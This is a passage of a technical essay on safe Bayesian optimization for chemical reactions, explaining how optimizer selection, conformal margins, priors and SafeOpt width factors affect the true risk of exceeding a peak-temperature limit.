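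The chemist can get a band that covers all ten solvents at once by dividing the 2.3% risk equally among them. Each solvent is then allowed a 0.23% risk, which requires 2.84 standard deviations instead of 2. This works however the ten errors are related, and if they are independent, the exact figure is only slightly lower, at 2.83. The edge moves from a predicted 140 °C to 135.8 °C. At 1.25 g per hour per degree in the running example, this loses about 5 g of product per hour. The loss grows slowly with the number of candidates, since a hundred solvents would require about 3.5 standard deviations.

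SafeOpt's theorem gives this kind of guarantee over all conditions and rounds, so selection does not invalidate it as long as its assumptions hold. But a larger multiplier does not correct a wrong standard deviation. If the true standard deviation of the errors is 10 °C instead of the stated 5 °C, the best-looking of ten solvents still carries a risk of about 55% with a margin of 2.84 stated standard deviations.

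A bound for a randomly drawn condition fails for a different reason. It limits the average risk over random draws, but the optimizer does not draw at random. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* proves that such a bound alone does not limit the risk of the chosen condition. The proof uses two settings, $u$ and $v$, each between 0 and 1. A condition is safe if $u + v \le 1$, but the model leaves out $u$ and accepts any condition with $v \le 1$. The model's error is therefore exactly $u$.

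With random conditions and a coverage target of 90%, split conformal prediction sets a margin of about 0.9, so the acceptance rule becomes $v \le 0.1$. An optimizer whose objective favours a high $v$ goes to this edge, and the objective also pushes $u$ to one end of its range. The chosen condition is safe if the objective favours a low $u$, but if it favours a high $u$, the true sum is 1.1, which is a violation. The risk at the chosen condition can therefore be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on how often each objective occurs, even though the margin still covers 90% of random conditions. Raising the coverage target does not help, because the margin always stays below 1.

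Statisticians often correct for non-random test conditions by giving more weight to calibration points that resemble the test conditions. The same paper shows that the usual form of this correction cannot be used when the learned limit is active, because every chosen condition then lies exactly on the boundary of the accepted set. If the errors vary continuously, a random draw has zero probability of landing on that boundary, so no weighting of random points can reproduce the optimizer's choices.

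A long-run violation rate is calculated from the experiments the optimizer chose, so selection does not invalidate it. But a method that reaches its target rate by adjusting after violations offers little protection for the first choice among ten solvents.

### When a posterior probability survives

The 2.3% from the Gaussian process is a posterior probability for one given condition, meaning the probability that the model assigns after taking in the data. Statisticians have disputed whether selection invalidates it. Dawid argued in 1994 that a Bayesian doesn't need to adjust for selection, because the posterior already takes into account all the data, including the results that led to the choice. If the data show that solvent 7 looks best, the fact that somebody picked it for this reason adds no information.

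Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrated the argument with 1,000 simulated drug tests. Each had ten compounds, with true activities drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and measured with an error variance of 4. Senn picked one compound at random in half of the runs and the one with the highest measurement in the other half. With these variances, a Bayesian expects the true activity to be one fifth of the measured one. The slope of true activity against measured activity was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher measurements, but a given measurement predicted about the same true activity in both groups, because reducing it to a fifth had already allowed for lucky errors.

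The argument requires the prior to be right, meaning what the model treats as plausible before any data, including how similar the solvents are. In the solvent example, the model treats the ten solvents as unrelated, so a low prediction counts as evidence that a solvent runs cooler. But all ten are alike, and a low prediction is only error. Senn (2013) describes an equivalent case in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*. If someone takes 200 measurements of one treatment, splits them into ten groups of 20 and reports only the group with the highest mean, even a Bayesian must allow for the choice, because the other nine groups contain information about the same treatment.

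The remedy is a prior in which solvents can resemble each other. Suppose the true peaks of the $K$ solvents at a given feed vary around an unknown common mean with a standard deviation of $\tau$. Let $x_i$ be the separate prediction for solvent $i$, with an error of $\sigma = 5$ °C, and $\bar{x}$ the average of all $K$ predictions. If nothing is known about the common mean in advance, the posterior mean and variance for solvent $i$ are

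$$\hat{p}_i = \bar{x} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(x_i - \bar{x}), \qquad s^2 = \frac{\sigma^2\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2} + \frac{\sigma^4}{K(\sigma^2 + \tau^2)}.$$

The model moves every prediction towards the average, and moves it further the more alike the solvents are assumed to be. With $\tau = 0$, all ten solvents get the same prediction, so selection can't favour one that looks better by chance. The standard deviation falls to 1.6 °C because ten predictions are combined into one. The edge can then move out to a predicted 146.8 °C, where the risk is 2.3%. The right prior therefore removes the selection effect and also allows a faster feed.

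The chemist doesn't need to know that the solvents are exactly alike. If she sets $\tau$ to 2 °C, the model keeps only 14% of each solvent's difference from the average, so a solvent that seemed 7.7 °C cooler is now estimated to be 1.1 °C cooler. The standard deviation is 2.4 °C, and the edge is at a predicted 145.3 °C. If the solvents are in fact alike, the one that looks best has a risk of about 1.2%.

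But a prior that makes the solvents too similar causes a different error. Suppose $\tau$ is set to zero while the true peaks differ with a standard deviation of 5 °C. The model then gives all ten solvents the same prediction, with a standard deviation of 1.6 °C. If the chemist picks one of them for its price and runs it at the edge, the real risk is 26%.

Senn calls this dependence on the prior disturbing. In one of his examples, the best compound has a measured activity of 3, the others average 1, and the error variance is half the prior variance. If the compounds are unrelated, the best one's expected true activity is 2. For five identical compounds, his formula gives 1.27. Measuring a single compound would not show which prior is right, and measuring ten gives only a rough idea of how much they differ. In a comment accompanying Senn's later article, Dawid agrees that optimization can increase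 the prior's influence so much that a conventional prior leads to conclusions nobody should believe.

The Bayesian argument therefore keeps a stated risk valid only as far as the prior describes the real chemistry. For a Gaussian process, the prior includes the kernel, its length scales, and the way it relates one solvent to another. Giving every solvent its own unrelated model amounts to assuming that the solvents share nothing. If the chemist expects them to be similar, she should build that similarity into the model before the campaign, because the optimizer will exploit the omission from its first choice on.

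### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know the solvent problem in a simpler form. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that if someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, its actual value will on average fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. They recommend Bayesian methods that adjust the estimates before the choice.

The shortfall depends on how much the options really differ. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* that paper (2007) gives these figures for three options, in units of the standard deviation of the estimates.

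| Separation between true values | Expected disappointment | Probability of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

For solvents with a model error of 5 °C, a disappointment of 0.85 means the winner's true peak is 4.2 °C higher than predicted. If the solvents' true peaks are 15 °C apart, the difference is about 0.4 °C. The effect is therefore largest when the candidates are similar, and chemists often screen such sets, such as several similar alcohols as solvents. Because of a simulation error, the original paper gave the disappointment at a separation of 1 as only 0.22, which made moderately different candidates look much safer than they are.

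The best correction also depends on how much the options truly differ. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, simulated online experiments in which a company picks the best-performing version of a product. The uncorrected estimate of the winner's value did best when the versions differed a lot, but when they were similar, the best method was cross-fitting, which uses separate parts of the data to pick the winner and to estimate its value.

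The optimizer's curse concerns the average shortfall in the quantity being maximized, whereas a safety bound concerns the tail of a different quantity. In the solvent example, an average error of 7.7 °C puts the true peak at 147.7 °C, which is not a violation. The 20.6% chance of a violation comes from cases where the largest error is larger than this average. The yield model has its own optimizer's curse, so the chosen condition will probably produce somewhat less than predicted, but the only loss is product. Adding 7.7 °C to the winner's predicted peak corrects the average error, but the chemist still needs a bound on how far the true peak can lie above the corrected prediction.

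### How far Goodhart's law applies

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens, two of which resemble the effects at the edge of the safe set.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the true goal plus bell-shaped noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. The choice among ten equivalent solvents is an extreme case, because their scores differ only by noise. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, by using Bayes' rule. These statements are compatible. No prior can make the winner as good as its raw score, but with the right prior we can predict how much worse it will be, and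 a valid risk bound needs only that prediction.

The fit is loose because a safe optimizer only requires the predicted peak to pass a threshold and does not try to maximize predicted safety. Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model also accepts every state whose measure passes a threshold, which closely matches an estimated safe set, but the pressure in their model comes from raising the threshold. In the chemical campaign, the threshold stays fixed and the pressure comes from trying to make more product, so any regressional effect depends on whether faster feeds go with optimistic errors in the safety model.

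Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization leads into conditions where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In one version, the model approximates the process well where the data lie but poorly elsewhere. A straight line may fit the peak temperature well at slow feeds but miss the curvature at fast ones. In the other version, the process itself changes. Above some temperature, a decomposition reaction that no cooler run could have revealed may start and release additional heat. Manheim and Garrabrant also mention measuring instruments that read too low beyond their design range, as a wind gauge might in a storm. A heat-flow sensor could do the same in a fast reaction.

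Both versions can make the safety model understate its uncertainty at the edge. The word "extremal" is slightly misleading, because edge conditions have extreme feed rates and temperatures compared with the earlier experiments, but their predicted safety is only barely acceptable. A model can also understate its uncertainty equally everywhere. In that case, no relationship breaks down at the edge, and optimization only exposes a fault the model already had. The effect of position is not a case of Goodhart's law, because it occurs even when the model is perfectly correct.

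A better prior can remove the regressional effect using data the chemist already has, but it does much less against a decomposition reaction that appears nowhere in her data. To guard against that, she needs measurements near the limit, knowledge of the chemistry, or a larger distance from the limit.

### Will the edge data correct the model?

One objection is that the optimizer keeps measuring at the edge, so its measurements will reveal if the model overestimates safety there, and the model should become most accurate where accuracy matters.

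The objection holds for a short, closed list. Suppose the chemist tries the best-looking of ten similar solvents first and measures its peak. The chance that one of the other nine also has an error above 10 °C is only 2.1% (the chance that at least two of the ten do). If she ran all ten at their edges, in any order, she would expect 0.23 violations in total. Choosing the best-looking solvent first leaves that total unchanged but puts most of it in the first query.

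However, measuring a peak of 155 °C improves the next prediction only after the violation has happened. If the chemist now adds ten new solvents, with separate predictions and the same independent errors, there is again a 20.6% chance that at least one prediction is at least 10 °C too low.

With continuous settings, new candidates keep appearing without anyone adding them, because each measurement corrects the model only near the tested condition. Suppose the model predicts a peak of 140 °C at some process temperature, the measured peak is 146 °C, and the bell-shaped kernel has a length scale of 10 °C. If we ignore measurement noise and earlier nearby runs, the prediction rises by 6 °C at the tested condition, by 3.6 °C at a process temperature 10 °C away, and by 0.8 °C at 20 °C away. There, the stated standard deviation is still 4.95 °C, almost the same as before the measurement.

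Each measurement can also move the edge. If a result is hotter than predicted, the safe set shrinks around the tested condition, and a different part of the edge now has the best predicted output. If the result is cooler, the set grows and the edge moves outward. In both cases the next query is likely to lie where the last measurement has less influence. The optimizer therefore moves away from places where it has found an optimistic error and toward places where it has not yet found one. This stops once the models are accurate enough around the best condition for the optimizer to settle there, so the objection becomes stronger late in a campaign, particularly one with few settings.

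Aircraft design offers some evidence of how models perform under such a search. In *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), optimizers designed wings using compute-intensive airflow simulations that often failed to give a result. Across all methods, 4,009 of the 6,629 requested evaluations returned no score. Models were trained on earlier designs to predict these failures, then tested on pairs of one failing and one working wing. On held-out designs of the same kind, they rated the failing wing as more likely to fail in 65 to 71% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On designs that the optimizers proposed, they did so in 41 to 75% of pairs, depending on the task and model. Feedback from the simulations helped optimizers recommend working wings, but only when it changed which designs they proposed next. The optimizers could learn from failures in this way because each one wasted only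 computing time.

Edge data also correct the stated uncertainty slowly. With fixed kernel settings, even a surprising measurement does not widen the band. Refitting the settings can widen it, but this takes several results. Suppose the true errors are twice as large as stated and the chemist makes six edge queries with independent errors. Her estimate of the true standard deviation would still be uncertain by almost 30%, and there would already be a 65% chance that at least one of the six queries was a violation.

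## Measure the safety model at the conditions the optimizer picks

The risks calculated for the ten solvents assume a size for the safety model's errors. In a real campaign, nobody knows how large those errors are at the edge of the estimated safe set or how strongly the optimizer favours the optimistic ones. The chemist can find out by comparing predictions with measurements, but she needs three groups of conditions because a random test set is not enough.

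### Random, unchosen and chosen conditions

Suppose the safety model has a margin of 10 °C, and a condition counts as covered if its true peak is at most 10 °C above the prediction. At the edge, where the prediction is 140 °C, every uncovered condition is a violation. At a predicted 115 °C, an uncovered condition has a true peak above 125 °C. That is harmless, but it shows that the model was wrong by more than its margin. Measuring coverage therefore makes use of the cool runs too.

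One group contains random conditions that the model has not seen. In a simulation, they can come from the whole range of settings, but in a laboratory the chemist should draw them from the estimated safe set. If coverage is below target for this group, the model or its calibration is faulty in general, and she should fix that first.

Another group consists of conditions near the limit that the optimizer did not choose. If the optimizer asks for a run with a predicted peak of 139.5 °C, the chemist lists other accepted conditions predicted between 139 and 140 °C and draws one by lot. If these conditions have lower coverage than the random ones, the model is worse near the limit, perhaps because it has few data there, and more measurements there would help.

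The chosen conditions are the optimizer's own queries. They are as close to the limit as the unchosen edge conditions, so any further loss of coverage comes from the optimizer's selection. The optimizer may favour candidates whose peak the model underpredicts, as with the ten solvents, or the objective may push the settings to a part of the edge where the model predicts poorly, such as the highest permitted concentration. The comparison doesn't separate these two causes, but a safe margin has to allow for both.

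### Exact coverage, arbitrary risk

Split conformal prediction, the usual source of such a margin, guarantees coverage for random conditions only. As in the first section, the chemist takes her margin from the sorted errors on $m$ random conditions that she set aside. It is the $k$-th smallest error, with

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(m+1) \rceil,$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the coverage target. If no two errors are equal, the chance that a new random condition is covered is exactly $k/(m+1)$, however bad the model is. With 99 conditions and a target of 90%, that is exactly 90%.

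This guarantee does not limit the risk at the chosen condition, as the previous section showed with an example from *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, a preprint by Thind, Sun, Liang and Yang. In that example, a condition with settings $u$ and $v$ is safe if $u + v \le 1$, but the model ignores $u$, so its error is $u$ and the margin is about 0.9.

Coverage is 90% among random conditions, because $u$ is below 0.9 in 90% of cases. It is also about 90% among unchosen edge conditions, which all have $v$ near 0.1 but still have a random $u$. The optimizer, however, sets $u$ to 1 or 0, depending on the objective. If 70% of objectives favour a high $u$, coverage at the chosen conditions is 30% and the risk is 70%.

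Setting aside more conditions would only bring the margin closer to 0.9. Removing the model's bias wouldn't help either. If the model adds ½, the average value of $u$, its errors average zero and the margin shrinks to about 0.4. But the error at $u = 1$ is then 0.5, still larger than the margin.

### The gap in two simulated plants

Thind and colleagues measured coverage for all three groups on two simulated plants, each with five settings. One is a membrane reactor that turns methane into benzene and hydrogen, where the learned constraint is a minimum benzene flow. The other is the Williams–Otto plant, a standard test problem with a recycle loop, where the constraint is a minimum product flow.

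One safety model was a formula found by a program that uses a language model to propose equations, and the other was a small neural network. The margin was either constant or scaled. A scaled margin is the size of the error that a second network predicts at each condition, multiplied by a factor from split conformal prediction. If the second network predicts errors of 2 °C at one condition and 6 °C at another, and the factor is 2, the margins are 4 °C and 12 °C.

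For each of six combinations, they did five runs with a coverage target of 90%. In each run, a solver minimized 100 random cost functions over the accepted conditions, and the 100 resulting conditions formed the chosen group. The table gives the range of coverage across the five runs.

| Plant, model and margin | Random | Unchosen, near the edge | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane, formula, constant | 91% | 87.5–92% | 53–71% |
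| Methane, network, constant | 95.5–99% | 85.5–99% | 19–60% |
| Methane, network, scaled | 95.5–99% | 79–93% | 17–46% |
| Methane, formula, scaled | 98–99% | 99–100% (two runs) | 80–100% |
| Williams–Otto, formula, constant | 89.5% | 99–100% | 74–78% |
| Williams–Otto, network, constant | 89.5–94% | 99–100% | 53–88% |

Coverage at the chosen conditions was below 90% in 26 of the 30 runs. In three runs, the search found no unchosen conditions near enough to the edge. In 26 of the remaining 27, coverage was 12 to 70 percentage points lower at the chosen conditions than at the unchosen ones.

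In the Williams–Otto results, the unchosen conditions near the edge had better coverage than the random ones. A chemist who tested the model on random conditions, and then on random conditions close to the limit, would have been reassured both times, even though the margin failed at about a quarter of the conditions the optimizer chose with the formula. On methane, the lowest coverage of all came from the network with the scaled margin, which is designed to grow where the model is poor. It lost some coverage near the edge, but much more at the chosen conditions.

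This evidence is weaker than the count of 26 runs suggests. All five runs for a given plant used the same formula, and with the constant margin, its coverage of random conditions never changed. Those runs use new draws of the cost functions but do not test five separate models.

The matching was also loose, because an unchosen condition qualified if its predicted value plus margin fell within the range spanned by the middle 90% of the chosen conditions. In most methane runs, this range was 5 to 6 units of benzene flow wide, whereas a point that Thind and colleagues selected for being well inside the limit was only 4.7 units inside. Some of the "near" conditions may therefore have been deep in the safe set, and position may still explain part of the gap. The procedure above would avoid this by pairing every chosen condition with an unchosen one at almost the same prediction.

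### Why the margin barely reduced violations

In a separate experiment, Thind and colleagues counted violations instead of measuring coverage. They added the Hanoi water network as a benchmark, where the settings are eight pipe diameters and every junction must keep a minimum pressure. They solved 200 objectives in each of five runs per benchmark, with and without a 90% conformal margin.

| Benchmark | Violations without margin | Violations with margin |
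|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The same models with the same margin covered between 88.9% and 94.0% of random conditions.

The conformal margins had little effect here because the fitting method penalized optimistic errors more than pessimistic ones, so the models were already cautious at most training points. The margin that brought them to 90% coverage was therefore small, and in two runs it was slightly negative, which relaxed the limit. This result doesn't show that conformal margins do nothing in general. It is more informative to compare the violation rate of 35 to 49% with the 10% that a reader might expect from a "90% margin".

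In 6 of the 15 runs, the margin led to a few more violations. Two of these were the runs with a negative margin. In the other four, the margin was positive, but violations rose by one or two in 200. This can happen because a tighter limit changes which condition is best, and the new best condition may have a larger error than the old one.

The choice of objectives also inflates these rates. The objectives came in equal numbers from five families, two of which steered the solver toward conditions where the model was known to be too optimistic. If every objective in those two families ended in a violation, they would account for 40 percentage points of the overall rate, so the other three families must have had a violation rate of at least 14% on methane and Hanoi. On Williams–Otto, the two families could account for all the violations. The coverage experiment is better evidence for an ordinary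 campaign because its cost functions were drawn without regard to the model's errors.

### Pulling the optimizer inward

If coverage falls because of the conditions the optimizer picks, the loss should disappear when it picks conditions elsewhere. Thind and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to each cost function for distance from a fixed point well inside the learned limit. The penalty is a weight $\lambda$ times the mean squared distance across settings, with each distance first divided by the width of that setting's permitted range. A larger $\lambda$ therefore pulls the solver more strongly toward the fixed point. The models and margins stayed the same. As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 1,000, coverage at the chosen conditions rose too, reaching 100% in 28 of the 30 runs.

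This rules out a model that is equally poor everywhere. But it doesn't separate the effect of being near the edge from the effect of being chosen by the solver, because the penalty both moves the solver away from the edge and makes it less selective. With a strong enough penalty, all 100 cost functions lead to nearly the same condition, so 100% coverage shows little more than that the model is not too optimistic there.

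A chemist can run a milder version of this test by repeating several of the optimizer's recipes at slower feeds, say with predicted peaks of 130 and 120 °C. If a recipe's prediction errors shrink at the lower temperatures, the model is overconfident specifically near the limit. If they stay the same, the model is too optimistic about that recipe at every feed rate, as it would be for the winning solvent.

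### A conflicting result on the same reactor

Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) introduced the scaled margin in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* and reported much better results on the same methane reactor. They simulated 1,000 runs with measurement noise, used 800 to fit the model and 200 to calibrate the margin, and minimized 100 random cost functions. With a target of 90%, at least 90% of the designs chosen with each of the four model types met the true constraint. No model type reached the target without the margin.

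In the coverage experiment, Thind and colleagues drew their cost functions the same way, yet the scaled margin with a network covered only 17 to 46% of the chosen conditions. Part of the difference comes from what each group counted. A design well inside the limit can be uncovered and still meet the constraint, so 17% coverage does not imply 83% violations. But when Thind and colleagues counted violations for the scaled margin at its published setting, they found a rate of 33% on methane. That test used formulas as models and included the objectives aimed at the model's weak spots. Ovalle and colleagues also used a solver that finds the global optimum to within 1%, while the coverage experiment used a local search from 12 starting points. Nobody has yet varied these differences one at a time, so the conflict is unresolved.

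Ovalle and colleagues also prove a guarantee for every accepted condition, but it depends on an assumption that fails whenever the optimizer accepts an unsafe condition. They assume that, among truly unsafe conditions, acceptance does not affect whether the band contains the true value. In the running example, the optimizer accepts a condition with a true peak of 155 °C only if the whole band lies below 150 °C, so the band misses the true value. Coverage among accepted unsafe conditions is therefore always zero, but the proof requires at least 90%. The assumption can hold only if the optimizer never accepts an unsafe condition, which is a stronger claim than the one the theorem is meant to establish.

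Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption could fail if conditions with poor coverage are overrepresented in the accepted region. They checked coverage on 1,000 random conditions grouped by true output and found it close to target or better. But random conditions are the only group where everyone expects the margin to hold. Their 90% success rate applies to that reactor, those models and those cost functions, and the theorem is no reason to expect it elsewhere.

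### From one optimization to a campaign

Both studies of the methane reactor kept the model fixed while the solver minimized one cost function after another, whereas a campaign pursues one objective and refits the model after every query. The constraints were also minimum flows or pressures, which may be smoother than a peak temperature near the onset of a decomposition reaction. Both studies ran entirely in simulation, where checking an unsafe condition does no harm.

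Feedback covariate shift occurs when a model's own predictions determine the conditions on which it is tested next. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* and mention Bayesian optimization as a case. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, 2022) provides some evidence of its effect, from tests on two mathematical functions with 20 settings each. Over 25 trials, the Gaussian process's bands had reasonable coverage on random held-out data, but their coverage at the queried points varied widely, even when the search was restricted to a region around the best known point.

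So the gap between random and chosen conditions also appears when the model learns from each query. But Stanton and colleagues had no unchosen conditions to compare with, and they drew the starting data from one corner of the space, so many queries probably lay far from any data. They also measured coverage for the objective, not for a safety limit.

Comparisons of safety models need to account for how close to the limit each optimizer samples. *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) tested optimizers on controller settings for a machine axis, where the best settings lay far from the limit. Over 50 queries, SafeOpt with tuned model settings violated the limit more often than an ordinary constrained optimizer, because it deliberately sampled near the boundary to enlarge its safe set. A simple count of violations would make SafeOpt's model look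 worse than the other optimizer's, even if the two models were equally accurate at the same distance from the limit.

### What a laboratory would have to log

No published laboratory campaign appears to have compared all three groups, and the usual records would allow only part of the comparison. According to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), an autonomous laboratory's log typically includes sensor curves, yields, failed runs and the optimizer's decisions. The paper warns that the log contains only experiments the optimizer chose to run, so ordinary validation on it can make a model look more general than it is.

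Before each run starts, the chemist should save the predicted peak, the stated standard deviation and the margin, because a model refitted later will have been trained on the result. She should also save the model version, the list of accepted candidates with their scores, and whether the optimizer or a random draw selected the run. She needs the candidate list to pair the run with unchosen conditions that have the same predicted peak, and the model version to make both predictions with the same model.

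If an operator stops a feed because the vessel is heating too fast, the log may contain no peak temperature. Leaving out such aborted runs removes the errors that the comparison is meant to detect, so she should count them as uncovered unless the partial data show otherwise.

If the campaign began with randomly chosen runs, the chemist can use them as the random group, leaving out each in turn and predicting it from the others. The unchosen edge conditions require new experiments, each as risky as any other edge query. At the stated 2.3% risk each, twenty of these experiments have a 37% chance of at least one violation. If the model's errors are twice as large as stated, she should expect about three violations. Somebody should supervise these runs.

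Ten runs per group can be enough if she measures the size of the errors, not just whether they exceed the margin. Suppose each chosen run is the best-looking of ten new, equivalent solvents. Ten chosen runs would then average about 1.5 stated standard deviations hotter than predicted, give or take 0.2. Ten unchosen edge runs would average zero error, give or take 0.3, so the difference would be obvious. If she only counted runs whose errors exceeded the margin, she would find two or more among the ten chosen runs in only 64% of such tests.

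Rehearsing on existing data would avoid the hazard. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted in a Self-Driving Microfluidics Laboratory?* (2026) replaces the instrument with held-out rows of public data tables, so each "measurement" is a lookup. A chemist who has a table of measured peak temperatures for a similar reaction can let the optimizer pick rows from it. She can then draw unchosen rows with the same predicted peak and compare the errors in all three groups before running the first live experiment.

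## Check the assumptions behind the confidence band

SafeOpt's guarantee still holds after the optimizer chooses among candidates, but only if its assumptions about the reaction and the measurements are true. If one of them is false, the confidence band may be too narrow, which quickly raises the risk at the edge of the estimated safe set. The chemist should therefore check these assumptions before the first query.

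### What the width factor contains

The band extends a certain number of standard deviations to either side of the prediction. For this number, the width factor, Fiedler and colleagues use a formula that they derive from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori:

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right) - 2\ln\delta}.$$

Here $K_t$ is the kernel matrix and $\lambda$ is the noise variance (written $K$ and $\sigma^2$ in the first section), and $\delta$ is the tolerated probability that the band fails anywhere during the campaign.

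$B$ is an upper limit on the norm of the true function, which measures how strongly the function varies. The theorem treats the function as a sum of kernel-shaped hills and valleys, $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x, x_i)$, possibly with infinitely many terms. Its norm is

$$\|f\|_k = \sqrt{\sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(x_i, x_j)}.$$

Suppose the kernel for the peak temperature has a prior standard deviation of 20 °C. A single hill 20 °C high then has a norm of 1, and one 40 °C high has a norm of 2. A sharp rise between neighbouring conditions needs large hills and valleys side by side, which makes the norm much larger. $B$ allows for errors the model can make between measurements, even when the measurements have no noise.

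The second term accounts for measurement noise. The errors must average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. The determinant grows with the number of past queries and with how different they are.

For example, suppose $B = 2$, the noise is 2 °C (so that $R = \sqrt{\lambda} = 2$ °C) and $\delta = 2\%$. The width factor is then 5.8 after ten queries at the same condition, and 9.3 after ten queries so far apart that their results are practically uncorrelated. The running example uses a width factor of 2, which made every feed up to 5 g/min in the first section's table acceptable. With 5.8, the upper end of the band at 4 g/min would be just above 150 °C, and only the two seed feeds would remain acceptable.

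### Why implementations use a constant

Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a valid width factor. Published versions set the factor to 2, 3 or 4. The formula for it in the original SafeOpt paper has large numerical constants. A later, more common formula uses the maximum information gain, the most that any set of $t$ queries could reveal, which is hard to compute. Either formula can make the band so wide that the optimizer cannot explore at all, but fixed factors have worked in many robot experiments.

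A robotics group can try several constants and keep one that seems to work, but a chemist with a hard hazard limit can't tune this way because the trials could exceed the limit.

A computer can evaluate the determinant formula from the past queries, but the formula still requires $B$, an upper limit on the norm. Fiedler and colleagues say that typical engineering knowledge does not currently provide one. Calculating the norm from function values at a finite number of points gives only a lower limit. Other formulas help intuition by showing that the norm penalizes rapid variation, but they don't supply a number. Choosing a very large $B$ to be safe can stop the search, and without an estimate of the norm, it is hard to say what counts as very large.

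### What a wrong width factor does in simulation

To find out whether the constant matters in practice, Fiedler and colleagues first tested the band without an optimizer. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and simulated 10,000 noisy data sets for each. With the constant set to 2, the function left the band somewhere in 27% of the data sets. The standard deviation across these tests was larger than the average, so some functions probably left the band far more often than others. The measurements also came from only a quarter of the range on which they checked the band, so some failures may have been far from any data.

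They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one synthetic function, each time from a random safe starting point and with new noise. They knew the function's norm was 10 and set the Lipschitz constant 10% above its steepest slope. Violations occurred in 2,862 runs when the factor was fixed at 2, and in none when they used the valid factor with the true norm. When they used the same formula with a norm of 2.5, a quarter of the true value, violations occurred in 1,338 runs, although $\delta$ was 1%.

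The valid factor is always larger than the norm, so here it was more than 10. Using the constant 2 instead made the band less than a fifth as wide as the theorem requires.

These figures are per run, not per query. In the group's wider comparison, each run had 20 queries. If the same was true here and each failing run contained a single violation, the rate per query would be 1.4%, below the 2.3% allowed in the running example. The result therefore shows that the constant 2 does not keep a whole campaign safe, but the risk per experiment may still be within 2.3%. Fiedler and colleagues also do not separate edge queries from the rest, so the risk of an edge query may have been higher than the overall average.

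The wider comparison covered 100 functions, again with a norm of 10. Final performance is 0% if the recommended condition only just meets the safety threshold and 100% if it is the true optimum.

| Width factor | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs not started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula, norm 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
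| Formula, true norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula, norm 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

The counts of 2,862 and 1,338 failing runs correspond to the worst results among the 100 functions. Averaged over all 100, the norm of 2.5 met the 1% target. But the theorem's 1% limit applies to every function that meets its assumptions, and a chemist has only one reaction. She could rely on the average only if her reaction were a random draw from functions like these.

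The table also shows that a valid band can prevent exploration. With $B$ set to the true norm, nearly a third of the runs never started, presumably because the band was too wide for the safe set to grow. With $B$ at twice the true norm, more than two thirds never started. A chemist whose optimizer stays at the seed conditions will be tempted to reduce $B$ until it moves, which removes the guarantee.

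### Kernel, length scale and noise

A function's norm is defined only for a particular kernel and length scale. If the chemist assumes a longer length scale than the true one, describing the same function takes larger hills and valleys, so its norm rises. Some functions then have no finite norm.

Fiedler and colleagues tested this by making the model's length scale four times too long. Violations occurred even with the valid formula, but the reported figures conflict. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function, whose rate should be at least as high as the average. When they used the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale, performance hardly changed. They suspect the length scale matters more than the type of kernel.

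Many optimizers estimate the length scale from the data and refit it during the campaign, but SafeOpt's theorem assumes that it is fixed and correct from the start. Stenger and colleagues reviewed how 110 hardware studies chose their model settings. They warn that fixing the settings in advance is difficult and that a poor choice can make the optimization inefficient or unsuccessful. Fitting them to the data can also go wrong, because there are few data early in a campaign and the best-fitting noise level may be implausibly small or large. They recommend restricting the fit to ranges that make sense to an engineer. This is good advice for finding an optimum, but failing to find one is different from violating a safety constraint, such as their example of a reactor temperature that must never exceed a critical value. Restricting the range also does not make the length scale fixed and correct,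 as the theorem requires.

The noise limit is easier to check. Before the campaign, the chemist can repeat one of the seed conditions several times and measure the scatter, as Stenger and colleagues suggest for setting the model's noise range. But the noise may be larger in fast reactions than in the slow seed runs, and repeats don't reveal a systematic error. If the heat-flow sensor always reads 5% low, the repeats will still agree with each other, but the readings will violate the requirement that errors average zero.

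### How a runaway breaks the norm limit

The rate of an exothermic reaction grows exponentially with temperature, while the heat that a cooling jacket removes grows roughly in proportion to the temperature difference. The process is stable just below the point where the jacket can no longer remove heat as fast as the reaction releases it, but just above that point the temperature climbs on its own. In the simulation by Arellano-Garcia and colleagues, this change happened within 4 °C.

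Such a change needs a large norm. For any two conditions $x$ and $x'$,

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \|f\|_k \sqrt{k(x,x) + k(x',x') - 2k(x,x')}.$$

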